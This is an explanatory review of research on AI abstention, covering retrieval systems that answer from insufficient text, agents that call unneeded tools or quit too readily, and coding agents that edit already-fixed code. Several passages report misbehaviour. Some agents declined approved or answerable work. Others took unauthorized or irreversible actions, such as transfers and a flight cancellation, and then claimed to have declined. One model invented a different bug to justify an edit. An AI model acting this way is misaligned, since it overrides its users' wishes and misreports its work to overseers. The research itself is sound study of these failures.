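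RINSE adds up three scores. One measures whether the passages cover every part of the question, another measures whether any span looks like an answer, and the third comes from the activations of a small language model that processes the passages together. It corrects each score for the number of passages, because longer lists tend to score higher.

Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same case, RINSE ranked the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time. A yes-or-no prompt to GPT-6 Luna scored 78.4%, though it often gave both versions the same label, which earned half credit. This is another relative test, so a system can rank both versions of every case correctly and still have no cutoff that works across questions.

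The benefit was smaller when the researchers used one cutoff to decide whether to call the 12 models. On average, the share of cases the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1% when the text was insufficient and from 86.1% to 78.3% when it was sufficient. If 100 of 1,000 questions had insufficient text, the check would prevent about 12 unsupported answers and withhold about 70 supported ones. Some of those 70 might have been wrong, but if most were right, an unsupported answer would have to be more than five times as harmful as a withheld one to justify the check.

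Rejecting every case with insufficient context also discards some correct answers, because models sometimes answer correctly from memory or by guessing. Joren and colleagues found that leading models did so in 35% to 62% of these cases. They therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. On one dataset, this raised the accuracy of Gemma's answers by over 10 points when it answered only the questions it was most likely to get right. On another, the label did not help. The combination suits a general assistant better than a contract search, because an answer from memory is not evidence of what the contracts contain.

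### Training on passages that don't help

Fine-tuning on questions with unhelpful passages can go wrong in either direction. Joren and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 questions and changed 20% of the answers to "I don't know". These are the results on Musique, a set of questions that require several facts:

| Version | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
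| Fine-tuned, no "I don't know" | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| 20% "I don't know", chosen at random | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| 20% "I don't know", only for insufficient text | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

Fine-tuning on answers alone had removed abstention completely, and the "I don't know" examples restored very little of it. This may be partly because the researchers kept whichever saved version of each model gave the most correct answers, which favors versions that guess.

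Trust-Align 3B, another model fine-tuned to abstain, has the opposite problem of declining too often. In the Minecraft test it acknowledged missing information for 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for a similar model without that training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Out of 1,000 questions, it would decline 268 unanswerable ones and 395 answerable ones. Search probably failed to find the needed passage for about 63 of the answerable questions, so at most a small part of the 395 refusals was justified. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro conclude that this kind of training reduces one type of error while increasing the other.

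Counterpart examples may help here, as they did for speech recognition. *ERA* (2026) describes training a model on pairs of responses so that it learns to prefer an answer to "I don't know" when the documents support that answer. The method also rewards answering from memory when the documents are useless, so developers would have to leave that part out when training a system to report only what the documents contain.

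The labels need checking too. A developer might create null examples by collecting searches that missed the labeled document. With the best search system that Kochergin and Konovalov tested, most of those examples would contain the answer and teach the model to ignore it. A developer could instead pair each question with a random passage. Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues (2025) did this in *CLAPNQ* for 2,391 real search queries that had no answer in a given Wikipedia article, taking each passage from that article. The topic matches, but a random passage is probably easier to reject than the one a search engine ranks first.

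A stricter prompt takes less work than any of this and can work well. Peng and colleagues compared three prompts on Musique. A moderately strict one raised acceptable responses to unanswerable requests from 61.7% to 85.8%, but lowered correct answers from 49.0% to 44.0%. The strictest raised acceptable responses only slightly more, to 88.0%, and lowered correct answers to 16.0%. Developers should probably try a moderately strict prompt before training anything, and measure both rates.

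### When a near miss is useful

Someone searching may well prefer a related result to an empty page. The calculator article doesn't explain the AC button, but it might link to a page that does, or suggest a better search term. Rashtchian and Juan note that insufficient text can still fill a gap in a model's knowledge or clarify an ambiguous question. Their evidence comes from language models, but people plausibly benefit in the same way.

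This is a good argument against blank pages, but a system can return a null output without showing one. It can leave the answer field empty, state that no passage it found contains the answer, and list the calculator article under "related documents". The user still gets the article and doesn't have to work out whether it is meant to be the answer.

Near misses are riskier when the reader is a language model, as the Magma Cube answer shows. They also waste time when the user needs to know that nothing matches. A lawyer who asks which of a company's contracts contain a certain penalty clause may be hoping for an empty list. If the system always returns the ten closest contracts, the lawyer has to read all ten and still won't know whether the rest contain the clause.

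## Can agents learn to take no action?

An agent that acts when it shouldn't can send a payment or delete a file, whereas a search system that returns a useless passage wastes a reader's time. The agent may also have to decide whether to act many times during one task.

Doing nothing can be right for several reasons. The agent may have no tool that fits the request, or may not need one. The event it is watching for may not have happened yet, or the user may prefer not to be interrupted. Finally, the task may be one the agent cannot or should not carry out. Only this last case is abstention. In the others, an agent that understood the situation perfectly would still do nothing.

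### Requests that no tool fits

Developers give an agent a list of tools with descriptions, and the agent calls a tool by writing its name and input values. The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of this skill, has an irrelevance category in which none of the listed tools suits the request, and a model passes if it makes no call.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) points out two weaknesses in this test. First, the tools are often so unrelated to the request that the mismatch is obvious. Second, the scoring ignores what the model does instead of calling a tool, so a model that makes up tomorrow's weather passes as easily as one that says it has no weather tool.

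Their own test uses closer mismatches, such as a request for a student's grades when the only tool looks up student records. They started with requests that a listed tool could handle and wrote at most two altered versions of each. In one, they removed a detail the tool requires, so the model should ask for it. In the other, they changed the request to something related that the tool can't do, so the model should say it can't help. Every request needs outside information, so a model that answers directly is always making the answer up.

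The two tests measure different things. GPT-4o scored far higher than GPT-4-Turbo on the irrelevance category (83.8% to 35.6%) but slightly lower on When2Call (61.3% to 64.3%). Some models favored tools even when they had none. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, preferred a made-up tool call in 67% of the cases where the tool list was empty.

Ross and colleagues then trained models on such requests. These are the results for one with 8 billion parameters:

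| Training | Correct on When2Call | Made-up call when the list was empty | Correct calls (Berkeley) | Correctly made no call (Berkeley) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-use examples | 49.1% | 19% | 62.2% | 36.3% |
| When2Call examples added | 68.2% | 7.0% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| When2Call preference pairs added | 70.0% | 1.2% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Adding the examples directly made the model too reluctant to call tools. A cruder method, attaching random tools to unrelated instructions, had the same effect on a smaller model. Training on *preference pairs* avoided most of this problem. Each pair has a correct and an incorrect response to the same request, and training makes the correct one more likely relative to the incorrect one.

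The pairs also included more requests that needed a tool, and some pairs contrasted a correct call with a faulty one. Their advantage may therefore come as much from the balance of the data as from the training method. The smaller model still lost 3.9 points on correct calls. The Berkeley columns are more convincing because the same process generated the When2Call training and test questions.

### Tasks that need no tool

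A tool can fit a request and still be unnecessary, as when an agent uses a calculator to add 20 and 20. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that measures this kind of unnecessary tool use. It has easy, medium and hard versions of the same kinds of task. For example, an easy task is to name the capital of France, and a hard one is to answer a question about an invented place that no training data could cover.

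Models called tools freely on the easy tasks. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, about two per task. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced the calls, but it also removed calls they needed. On hard tasks, this prompt cut an average of 0.35 calls per task across six models and lowered accuracy by an average of 11.1 points.

Not every call on an easy task is a mistake. Suppose a model would answer wrongly without the tool with probability *p*, a call costs *c*, a wrong answer costs *w*, and the tool is always right. Calling it is then worthwhile when

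*p* > *c*/*w*

If a tool call costs 1 cent and a wrong answer does 50 cents of harm, the agent should use the tool whenever its chance of error is above 2%, so even an agent that is right 95% of the time should use it.

Tools are sometimes wrong, so an unnecessary call can reduce accuracy as well as cost money. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compared answers with and without a tool. The tool made the answer worse in 48 of 150 cases where the model already did well without it.

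Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations contain the information it needs to decide whether to use a tool. They labeled each task by whether the model could solve it without tools, then trained a simple classifier to predict that label from the model's activations just before it began to reply. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. It did nearly as well within each difficulty level, so it wasn't merely separating easy tasks from hard ones. It was right about 68% to 80% of the time when applied to ordinary factual questions without retraining.

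To use this signal, they had software start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Tool calls fell by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 points, though Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped from 79.5% to 69.7%.

Fine-tuning was much less effective than the classifier method. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples that showed a direct answer where the model had succeeded unaided and a tool call where it had failed. Its calls per task rose from 0.94 to 1.00, compared with 0.58 for the classifier method. Training may have worked better for When2Call because a mismatch between a request and a tool is visible in the text, while the need for a tool depends on the model's own ability. The researchers fine-tuned only on good examples, so preference pairs that penalize unnecessary calls might do better.

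### Waiting for an event

Someone who asks an agent to report when a share price reaches $500 wants it to do nothing until then. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of waiting with 100 tasks on ten imitation websites, including an email service and a stock-trading site. New messages arrive and prices change on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent does. Each simulation lasts ten minutes by default.

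In 38 of the tasks, the agent only has to watch for an event and report it. It passes if it reports at any time after the event, so an agent that always announced success after nine and a half minutes would pass nearly all of these tasks without looking at the page. The researchers therefore added 20 no-op tasks in which the event never happens. The agent passes these only if it is still watching when the simulation ends.

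The agent that announces early fails all 20 no-op tasks. An agent that never reports anything passes those 20 but fails the other 80, so the do-nothing baseline is 20%. However, passing the no-op tasks doesn't show that an agent is patient, because an agent that had frozen, like the robots trained on too many pauses, would pass them too.

Most of the agents passed 95% to 100% of these tasks. The exception was GPT-5.4 with a "sleep" tool that pauses for a set time, which passed only 70%. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents* explains that this agent gave up too early. In one case, the user had asked it to keep watching the chats for a mention of them by a certain colleague, but it checked, correctly reported that there was none, and stopped.

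The same model passed at least 95% of the no-op tasks with a different tool, "wait_for", which checks the page for changes every second and calls the model only when something new appears. This may help partly because the model has fewer chances to give up. If an agent has a 1% chance of quitting each time it checks, it will quit early 45% of the time over 60 checks, but only 5% of the time over five.

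Checking less often also costs less. When the researchers stretched the tasks to 40 minutes, replacing "sleep" with "wait_for" cut GPT-5.4's median cost from $4.65 to $0.48 and raised the number of tasks it completed from 56 to 69. If an agent has to wait, changing its tool is probably easier than retraining the model.

### Leaving the user alone

In SentinelBench, the user has said what to watch for, but a phone assistant that acts on its own initiative has to work out whether the user wants anything at all. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on an emulated Android phone with 64 tasks that come with no instruction. The agent receives the time, the place, the screen and a log of the user's past actions. It can act, ask for permission or stay silent.

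The same situation appears with four different users. When a user arrives at the office in the morning, the right choice may be to order coffee for one but do nothing for another who has no such routine. These cases work like null and counterpart examples because they differ only in the user's habits.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best overall, passing 44 of the 64 tasks. It acted in 70.8% of the cases that called for action. Qwen3.5-397B acted in only 31.8% of those cases, but stayed silent in 73.7% of the cases where nothing was needed. Another Qwen model, with 9 billion parameters, passed 65.6% of the 64 tasks despite doing very badly at most other phone tasks. Its score may not reflect good judgment about when to act, because an agent that always stayed silent would pass every task where silence was correct.

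Chen and colleagues sorted Claude's 20 failures by type. Twelve (60%) were unwanted interventions, and four (20%) were failures to act when needed. Although the sample is small, the results suggest that this model was more likely to interrupt than to miss something.

Asking for permission is a middle option between acting and doing nothing. It prevents unwanted actions but interrupts the user, so an agent that asks about everything has not learned when to stay silent.

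### Pairs that differ in one detail

An agent should decline a task if it lacks necessary information, if the instructions contradict each other, or if the action is too risky without approval. *AgentAbstain* covers eight such situations in 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a task the agent should complete and a version it should decline, which Liu and colleagues created by changing just one element. For example, one task asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the version the agent should decline, the file is marked 2024 but the official registry lists 2025.

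The main score, *paired accuracy*, is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both versions right. Suppose an agent ignores the details and acts with probability *p* on every task. Even if it carries out every action perfectly, its chance of getting both versions right is

*p*(1 − *p*)

The score is zero for an agent that always acts (*p* = 1) and for one that always refuses (*p* = 0). Its maximum is 25%, for an agent that acts half the time. If the score were a simple average over all tasks, always acting and always refusing would each earn 50%.

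Liu and colleagues tested 17 models:

| Model | Completed the task it should do | Declined the task it should not do | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| **Average of 17 models** | **80.6%** | **59.1%** | **45.7%** |

The top two models had almost the same paired accuracy but made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that declined more reliably than it acted. Across all models, success on one version of a task was nearly unrelated to success on the other. If the two were fully independent, the averages would give a paired accuracy of about 48%, close to the actual 45.7%.

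Models did best when they lacked the right tool, averaging 67% paired accuracy, and worst when pieces of evidence conflicted, averaging 28%. Developers who test only for missing tools will therefore overestimate how well their models do.

### Silent stops and late refusals

To pass the second version, an agent has to refuse explicitly or ask for clarification. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, it must also avoid the critical action. The researchers check the log for that action and use another language model to judge the final message.

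Agents met these requirements in 59.9% of the runs where they should have declined. In another 17.8%, they took no critical action but never said that they were declining. Counting these runs as correct would raise the total to about 78%, close to the success rate on tasks they should complete. Much of the gap between the two rates therefore comes from requiring agents to say that they are declining. This requirement is reasonable for abstention, because if the agent says nothing, a user can't tell whether it has declined or got stuck. A test of null outputs, such as an empty patch, might reasonably score the same silence as correct.

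The most harmful failures were rarer. In 2.6% of runs, the agent took the critical action and then claimed to have declined. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorized transfers of $500 after noting that the verification tool was missing. Three models attempted to transfer $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.

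When the problem emerged only during a task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had already returned the evidence, so more searching would not have prevented most of them. An agent could instead check every condition for the whole task before its first irreversible step. In the flight example, it would look for a suitable seat before canceling the old booking.

Agents can also waste many steps before correctly declining a task. Luo, Wen and Wang measured this in *Agentic Abstention*, using more than 28,000 shopping, computer-terminal and question-answering tasks, some of them impossible. In the shopping tasks, the strongest ordinary agent stopped promptly in 26.7% of the cases where it should have stopped, and within ten turns in 83.2%. Larger models were more likely to stop eventually, but not necessarily sooner.

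Luo and colleagues improved both rates without retraining the model. They had a system analyze 20 earlier runs and write a short set of rules about when to stop, then added those rules to the agent's instructions. The rate of prompt stopping rose to 57.4% and the rate of eventual stopping to 100%. An agent that refused every task would also reach 100%, so developers who copy the method should check how often it makes agents abandon tasks they could complete.

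### Instructing agents to quit

An even simpler method is to tell the agent that it may quit. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tried this with 12 models in 144 simulated situations involving things like bank accounts and door locks. The requests were harmless but left out important details. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

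Telling agents that they could quit raised their safety scores by 0.17 on average. Telling them they *must* quit if they could not rule out harm, or needed more information to proceed safely, raised the scores by 0.39, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score more than doubled, from 1.02 to 2.23, but it quit 72% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B almost never quit, and its safety score didn't improve.

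The loss of helpfulness was small in the test but may be larger in everyday use, because every situation in the test was risky or unclear. An agent that quits most of those might also quit safe tasks.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, included such tasks. Their test has 120 situations in which an agent should pause and 24 in which the user has clearly approved the action. They compared a plain prompt with a cautious one that told agents not to guess and to make sure the user wanted to go ahead. They also tested a program that checks each tool call before it runs. In the table, the first number is the share of unsafe actions prevented and the second is the share of approved tasks completed.

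| Model | Plain prompt | Cautious prompt | Checks before each call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |

With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o completed one of the 24 approved tasks, down from 19. GPT-5.4-mini improved on both measures. The effect of a prompt is therefore hard to predict, and developers need to test it on tasks the agent should complete.

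The checking program did better overall. It looks for missing details, confirms the state of the system and has a separate model judge whether the user approved the action. But the agents that used it were also told not to ask again once a user had said yes. Some of the recovery in approved tasks may come from that instruction alone, which would be much easier to add than the program.

### Disagreement about the cause

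Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian trace the tendency to act to training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. They argue that raters tend to prefer confident responses that complete the task, so models learn to go ahead even without the necessary information or approval. Benchmarks and product statistics that count only completed tasks then reinforce the habit.

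Their evidence for the first step is earlier research showing that chatbots trained this way tend to agree with users; they did not train any agents. Their plain prompt also told agents to work efficiently and "not delay", so the results with it don't show how agents behave without such pressure.

The Claude results fit this explanation poorly. With the plain prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to complete 17 of the 24 approved tasks, even though it was given the same instruction to hurry. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian describe this as the opposite form of the same bias. But that would make the bias hard to test, because both too much action and too little would count as evidence for it.

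Other researchers blame different stages of training. Ross and colleagues think tool-use datasets contain too few examples where the right choice is to make no call. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect reinforcement learning on coding tasks that always require a change. The best controlled evidence supports an explanation like Gloaguen's, though it comes from models answering questions rather than from agents. When Shi, Zhao and Song rewarded models for solving math problems that all had answers, the models largely stopped refusing unanswerable problems.

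These causes could all contribute. The When2Call results suggest that learning from preferences isn't harmful in itself, because training on preference pairs cut made-up tool calls from 19% to 1.2%. However, those preferences came from a program that knew which response was correct, not from people who might be impressed by a confident response.

Researchers could test this directly by measuring one model's paired accuracy after each stage of training. If human feedback is the main cause, the gap between acting and declining should widen at that stage. They could then repeat the stage with raters who see what each action led to, such as a canceled flight with no replacement. A smaller gap would be strong evidence that the original ratings caused the wider one. To test the rival explanation, they could repeat the reinforcement learning stage with some tasks that require no action.

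### Newer models

*AgentAbstain* includes older and newer models from several companies. The last column shows how often a model declined the task it should not do, counting only pairs in which it completed the task it should do.

| Models | Paired accuracy | Declined, if it completed the other task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.5 | 49.6% → 52.5% | 66.5% → 59.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 → V4 Pro | 41.4% → 36.9% | 50.2% → 42.3% |
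| Gemini 3 Flash → 3.1 Pro | 39.7% → 59.5% | 43.4% → 65.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.7 | 49.7% → 59.4% | 61.8% → 77.6% |

The Gemini and Claude rows show large improvements, but Flash and Haiku are their companies' smaller models, so the comparison mixes age with size. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are more comparable. GPT-5.5 had slightly higher paired accuracy, by an amount that could be chance, but it was less likely to decline when it should have. Among these models, newer versions did not consistently narrow the gap.

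All of the models tested have since been replaced, so the results can't show how well current models decline to act. Liu and colleagues' software can generate new pairs automatically, which would let researchers test current models on tasks that were not in their training data.

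## Can coding systems leave correct code alone?

Coding agents often receive reports of bugs that no longer exist, because somebody has already fixed them or several users have reported the same one. The correct output is then an empty patch. Gloaguen and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 49% of bug reports can be duplicates, so an agent that always edits the code would keep changing working software.

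The FixedBench benchmark has 200 real bug reports drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified. For each one, the researchers applied the developers' fix and then gave an agent the original report. In the standard setup, the agent could run the code, and the fix was the latest entry in the project's history. The agent could have learned that the bug was gone by reading that entry or trying to trigger the bug.

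Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-122B made unneeded edits in 35% to 65% of the tasks.

### What counts as an empty patch

An agent that finds a bug already fixed may still do something useful, such as adding a test that would catch the bug if it returned. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) found that the tests agents add to their patches caught 68% of the small bugs the researchers deliberately inserted.

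FixedBench filters each patch before counting it. It ignores comments, descriptions written inside the code, files without a code extension such as ".py", and files whose path contains a test marker such as "test_". If nothing is left, the patch counts as empty.

These rules can misclassify some patches. A leftover script called "reproduce.py" would count as an edit, while "test_reproduce.py" would not. An empty patch may also come from an agent that never reached a decision. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) describes a similar test that avoids this problem by using separate labels for agents that submit an empty patch and agents that run out of steps.

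### Four sets of instructions

Gloaguen and colleagues gave two of the models four different prompts. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone.

| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report and nothing else | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

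Telling agents to reproduce the bug did not help by itself, and it made GPT-5.4 mini worse. But that prompt also included an instruction to "fix the issue" afterwards, which implied that there was one. The last prompt had an instruction not to make changes if the bug was no longer present. Adding this instruction did not make either model worse at fixing real bugs on the ordinary version of the tasks.

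More reasoning made no significant difference. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from low to extra high increased its rate from 61.5% to 65.8%, with a margin of error of about 7 points. The same model scored 60.5% in the main test, also at the highest setting. Those two runs at the same setting differed by 5.3 points, more than the 4.3-point increase from low to extra high.

Better evidence that the bug was gone helped somewhat. When the researchers added a passing test for the bug, GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 70.0% of the tasks. When they instead removed the project's history and left the agent to install the software it needed, the rate fell to 52.5%. The last prompt still raised the rate to 85.0% under those conditions.

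### Editing after finding that the bug is gone

To see why agents edited working code, the researchers had GPT-5.4 label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. They checked these labels against their own for 50 runs. The model's labels were right 80.5% of the time and caught 75.0% of the behaviors that the researchers had marked. These are the results when Sonnet received only the bug report:

| | Runs that left the code alone | Runs that edited it |
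|---|---|---|
| Checked the project's history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Reproduced the bug before any edit | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Acknowledged that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

Sonnet edited the code in 70 runs, and in about 18 of these it had already detected that the bug was gone. In the rest, it apparently never did. An agent that always checked first would therefore avoid only some of the unneeded edits.

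The two problems are easier to tell apart in the runs where the prompt told Sonnet to reproduce the bug and then fix it. Sonnet acknowledged that the bug was gone in 79.5% of these runs but left the code alone in only 65.5%, so in at least 14% (28 of 200) it edited the code despite recognizing that the bug was gone. With the prompt that allowed it to make no change, Sonnet acknowledged the fix about as often (81.0%) but left the code alone in 80.5% of the runs. Permission to make no change mainly affected whether Sonnet edited the code after recognizing that the bug was gone.

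In 87.1% of the runs where Sonnet edited the code unnecessarily, it addressed a problem similar to the reported bug rather than the bug itself, and 47.1% of those runs included an edit that didn't change what the program does. The ETH SRI Lab describes a run in which another model, GLM-5, found that an earlier change had already fixed the bug. It then made up a different bug in unrelated code and edited that code to fix it, without checking whether the edit did anything.

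### When the existing fix is wrong

An agent that leaves code alone more often may have become better at recognizing correct code, or it may just edit less. To find out which, Gloaguen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 150 bugs for which a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had written a patch that failed the tests. They applied the faulty patch and gave the agent the original bug report, so this time the agent needed to edit the code.

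| Model and prompt | Left a correct fix alone | Left a wrong fix alone | Repaired the wrong fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, bug report only | 65.0% | 70.7% | 8.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, allowed to make no change | 80.5% | 81.3% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, bug report only | 60.5% | 77.3% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, allowed to make no change | 88.5% | 93.6% | 2.9% |

In every row, the agent left the wrong fix alone at least as often as the correct one. The small gaps mean little because the two sets of bugs differ, but an agent that could tell a working fix from a broken one should leave the working one alone much more often. This may be because agents take a recent change that mentions the bug as proof that somebody has fixed it.

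These bugs are harder than average, since GPT-5 nano had failed on all of them. Sonnet still fixed 27.3% of them when no patch was in place, and 8.7% when it had to start from the faulty patch.

### Are the instructions at fault?

Some of the disagreement about this research is over who should fix the problem. In an earlier version of the study, which used a different set of tasks, permission to make no change raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 24% to 77%. Seven, in *Coding Agents Aren't Broken. The Instructions Are*, argues that this improvement proves the model already had the ability. Seven adds that someone who says "fix this bug" has already asserted that there is one, and that many junior engineers would also change something rather than report that they had changed nothing. Seven accepts that better training would help, but thinks the researchers underrate how much better requests can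 help now.

The results from the four prompts support part of this argument, because the same model's rate ranged from 36.5% to 88.5% depending on the wording. But the default prompt contained only the bug report, with no instruction to fix anything, and GPT-5.4 mini still made unneeded edits in 39.5% of the tasks.

The test with wrong fixes is a stronger objection to the idea that permission to do nothing only unlocked an existing ability to judge the code. With that permission, agents left correct fixes alone more often but also ignored more of the wrong ones, as they would if the prompt had lowered their threshold for doing nothing.

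The prompt can still be worth using. It prevented 28 unneeded edits by GPT-5.4 mini for every 100 bugs that somebody had already fixed correctly. For every 100 bugs with a wrong fix, the agent made only about two fewer successful repairs, because most of the edits the prompt prevented would have failed. The greater danger is that the agent left 16 more of those 100 broken programs unchanged, and maintainers who trust its empty patches might close the bug reports.

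### Edits that go beyond the request

Newer models have since replaced those in FixedBench. Goel and colleagues tested whether 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, make unneeded changes in patches that work. They split each of 6,728 successful patches for SWE-bench Verified into blocks of changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

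On average, 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in the developers' own patches for the same bugs. Developers did 4.5 points better on a second measure that also used their patches as a guide, though it probably favors them. Agents' patches changed more than twice as many lines as the developers' patches, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation.

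Models differed widely in how much unneeded code they left. Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded blocks per task on average and Gemini left 1.23. Most unneeded blocks also changed what the program did, so a reviewer could not safely ignore them. When the researchers asked the models to justify every part of their patches and drop what they couldn't justify, the models removed about a third of the unneeded code but broke 1.8% of the working patches.

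Every task in this study needed an edit, so the results don't show whether newer models would submit an empty patch when the bug is gone. They do suggest that models also make unneeded edits when the bug is still there.

Unnecessary edits are easier to measure when researchers deliberately insert small bugs, because reversing the insertion is known to be enough. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an example where changing one line repairs the program. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including checks and data cleaning that no test required.

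Asking models to keep as much of the original code as possible reduced the average excess by about a third and raised the share of successful repairs by 2.3 percentage points. The instruction had no apparent drawback, but it didn't include the option of changing nothing, and every program had a bug.

Zhu and colleagues also trained models to make smaller edits. Supervised fine-tuning worked mainly on the kinds of bugs in the training data, while reinforcement learning carried over better to new kinds. If reinforcement learning on tasks that always need a change does cause action bias, as Gloaguen and colleagues suspect, the solution may be to change the reward rather than the training method.

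Ordinary tests often can't supply that reward. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, examined the tests in EDIT-Bench, a benchmark in which models edit existing code. They found 39 problems whose tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines. In 59% of these, the tests would miss unwanted changes elsewhere in the file. In one task, the model must add a component called dropout to a neural network. The tests count the dropout components, so a model could also alter the network's other layers and still pass.

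### Mistaken complaints

A user can also prompt an unneeded edit by complaining about code that works. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose code passed all 153 tests. When the user complained without naming a failing case, the agent rewrote the code, and three of the tests then failed.

Before agents read the user's reply, Bui had them write down their main claims about the code, the checks behind each claim and their confidence. If a complaint was vague and the agent had good evidence that the code worked, it kept the code and asked which case had failed. If the complaint was specific, the agent ran a check first.

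In two tests of patch review, Gemini 4.0 Argon abandoned correct work after mistaken criticism 8.9% and 10.4% of the time. It never did so when the written record was made before it read the criticism. Writing the same record afterward gave very little of this benefit. Telling agents to be more stubborn made them reject valid corrections too, which resembles what happened with the wrong fixes in FixedBench.

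This method is harder to apply to a stale bug report because the agent usually reads the report first, before it has gathered any evidence of its own to record.

### Training with a "no bug" answer

Researchers built the option of changing nothing into a repair model well before coding agents existed. In *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair*, Vasic, Kanade and colleagues (2019) studied bugs where a programmer used the wrong variable. In one case, a programmer copied a line that adds "object_name" to a list and forgot to change the name in the copy to "subject_name".

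An earlier approach checked the program one variable at a time, predicting which variable belonged in each place. It reported a bug if the prediction differed from the code and its probability exceeded a threshold. Vasic and colleagues instead trained a model to point to two places in the whole program, one where the wrong variable is used and one where the right variable appears. They added a position, numbered 0, that means "no bug".

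For every example with a bug, the training set included the same function without it. Half the examples therefore needed no fix, and each of these differed from its buggy counterpart by a single variable.

| Method | Correct functions left alone | Bugs found and repaired |
|---|---|---|
| One variable at a time, threshold 0.5 | 95.3% | 27.1% |
| One variable at a time, threshold 0.3 | 81.1% | 39.7% |
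| One variable at a time, no threshold | 42.2% | 55.8% |
| "No bug" position | 84.5% | 65.7% |

The new model repaired more bugs than the older method at any threshold, while leaving most correct functions unchanged. The "no bug" position may not account for all of the improvement, because the new model also processed the whole program at once.

Results on real company code were much worse. Among 41,672 correct functions and 4,592 with likely bugs, the model left 67.3% of the correct ones alone and repaired 15.8% of those with likely bugs. It raised about 13,600 false alarms and made 727 successful repairs, or roughly 19 false alarms for each successful repair. It classified 66.7% of the functions correctly, while a system that always answered "no bug" would have scored 90%.

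Part of the problem is that half of the training functions had no bug, compared with 90% of the real ones, so the model should have set its odds of "no bug" about nine times as high. That would have prevented many false alarms, but also some repairs. This difference can't explain why the model left a smaller share of correct functions alone than in the first test, because that share is calculated only from correct functions. The real code must also have differed from the training code in other ways.

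Recent training sets for coding agents often have no examples in which the correct output is no change. *FrogNano* (2026) keeps a task only if its hidden tests fail before the fix and pass afterwards. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes training only on tasks in which the agent is asked to modify the code.

Developers could adapt these tasks using the method behind FixedBench. Applying the correct fix before the agent starts turns a task into a null example, while applying a failed attempt creates a counterpart that still needs a fix. Reinforcement learning already produces plenty of failed attempts, and the existing tests can confirm that they failed. Training on both kinds would give an agent a reason to check whether a fix works rather than only notice that one exists. Gloaguen and colleagues used these tasks only for testing, so their results don't show how well the training would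 work.

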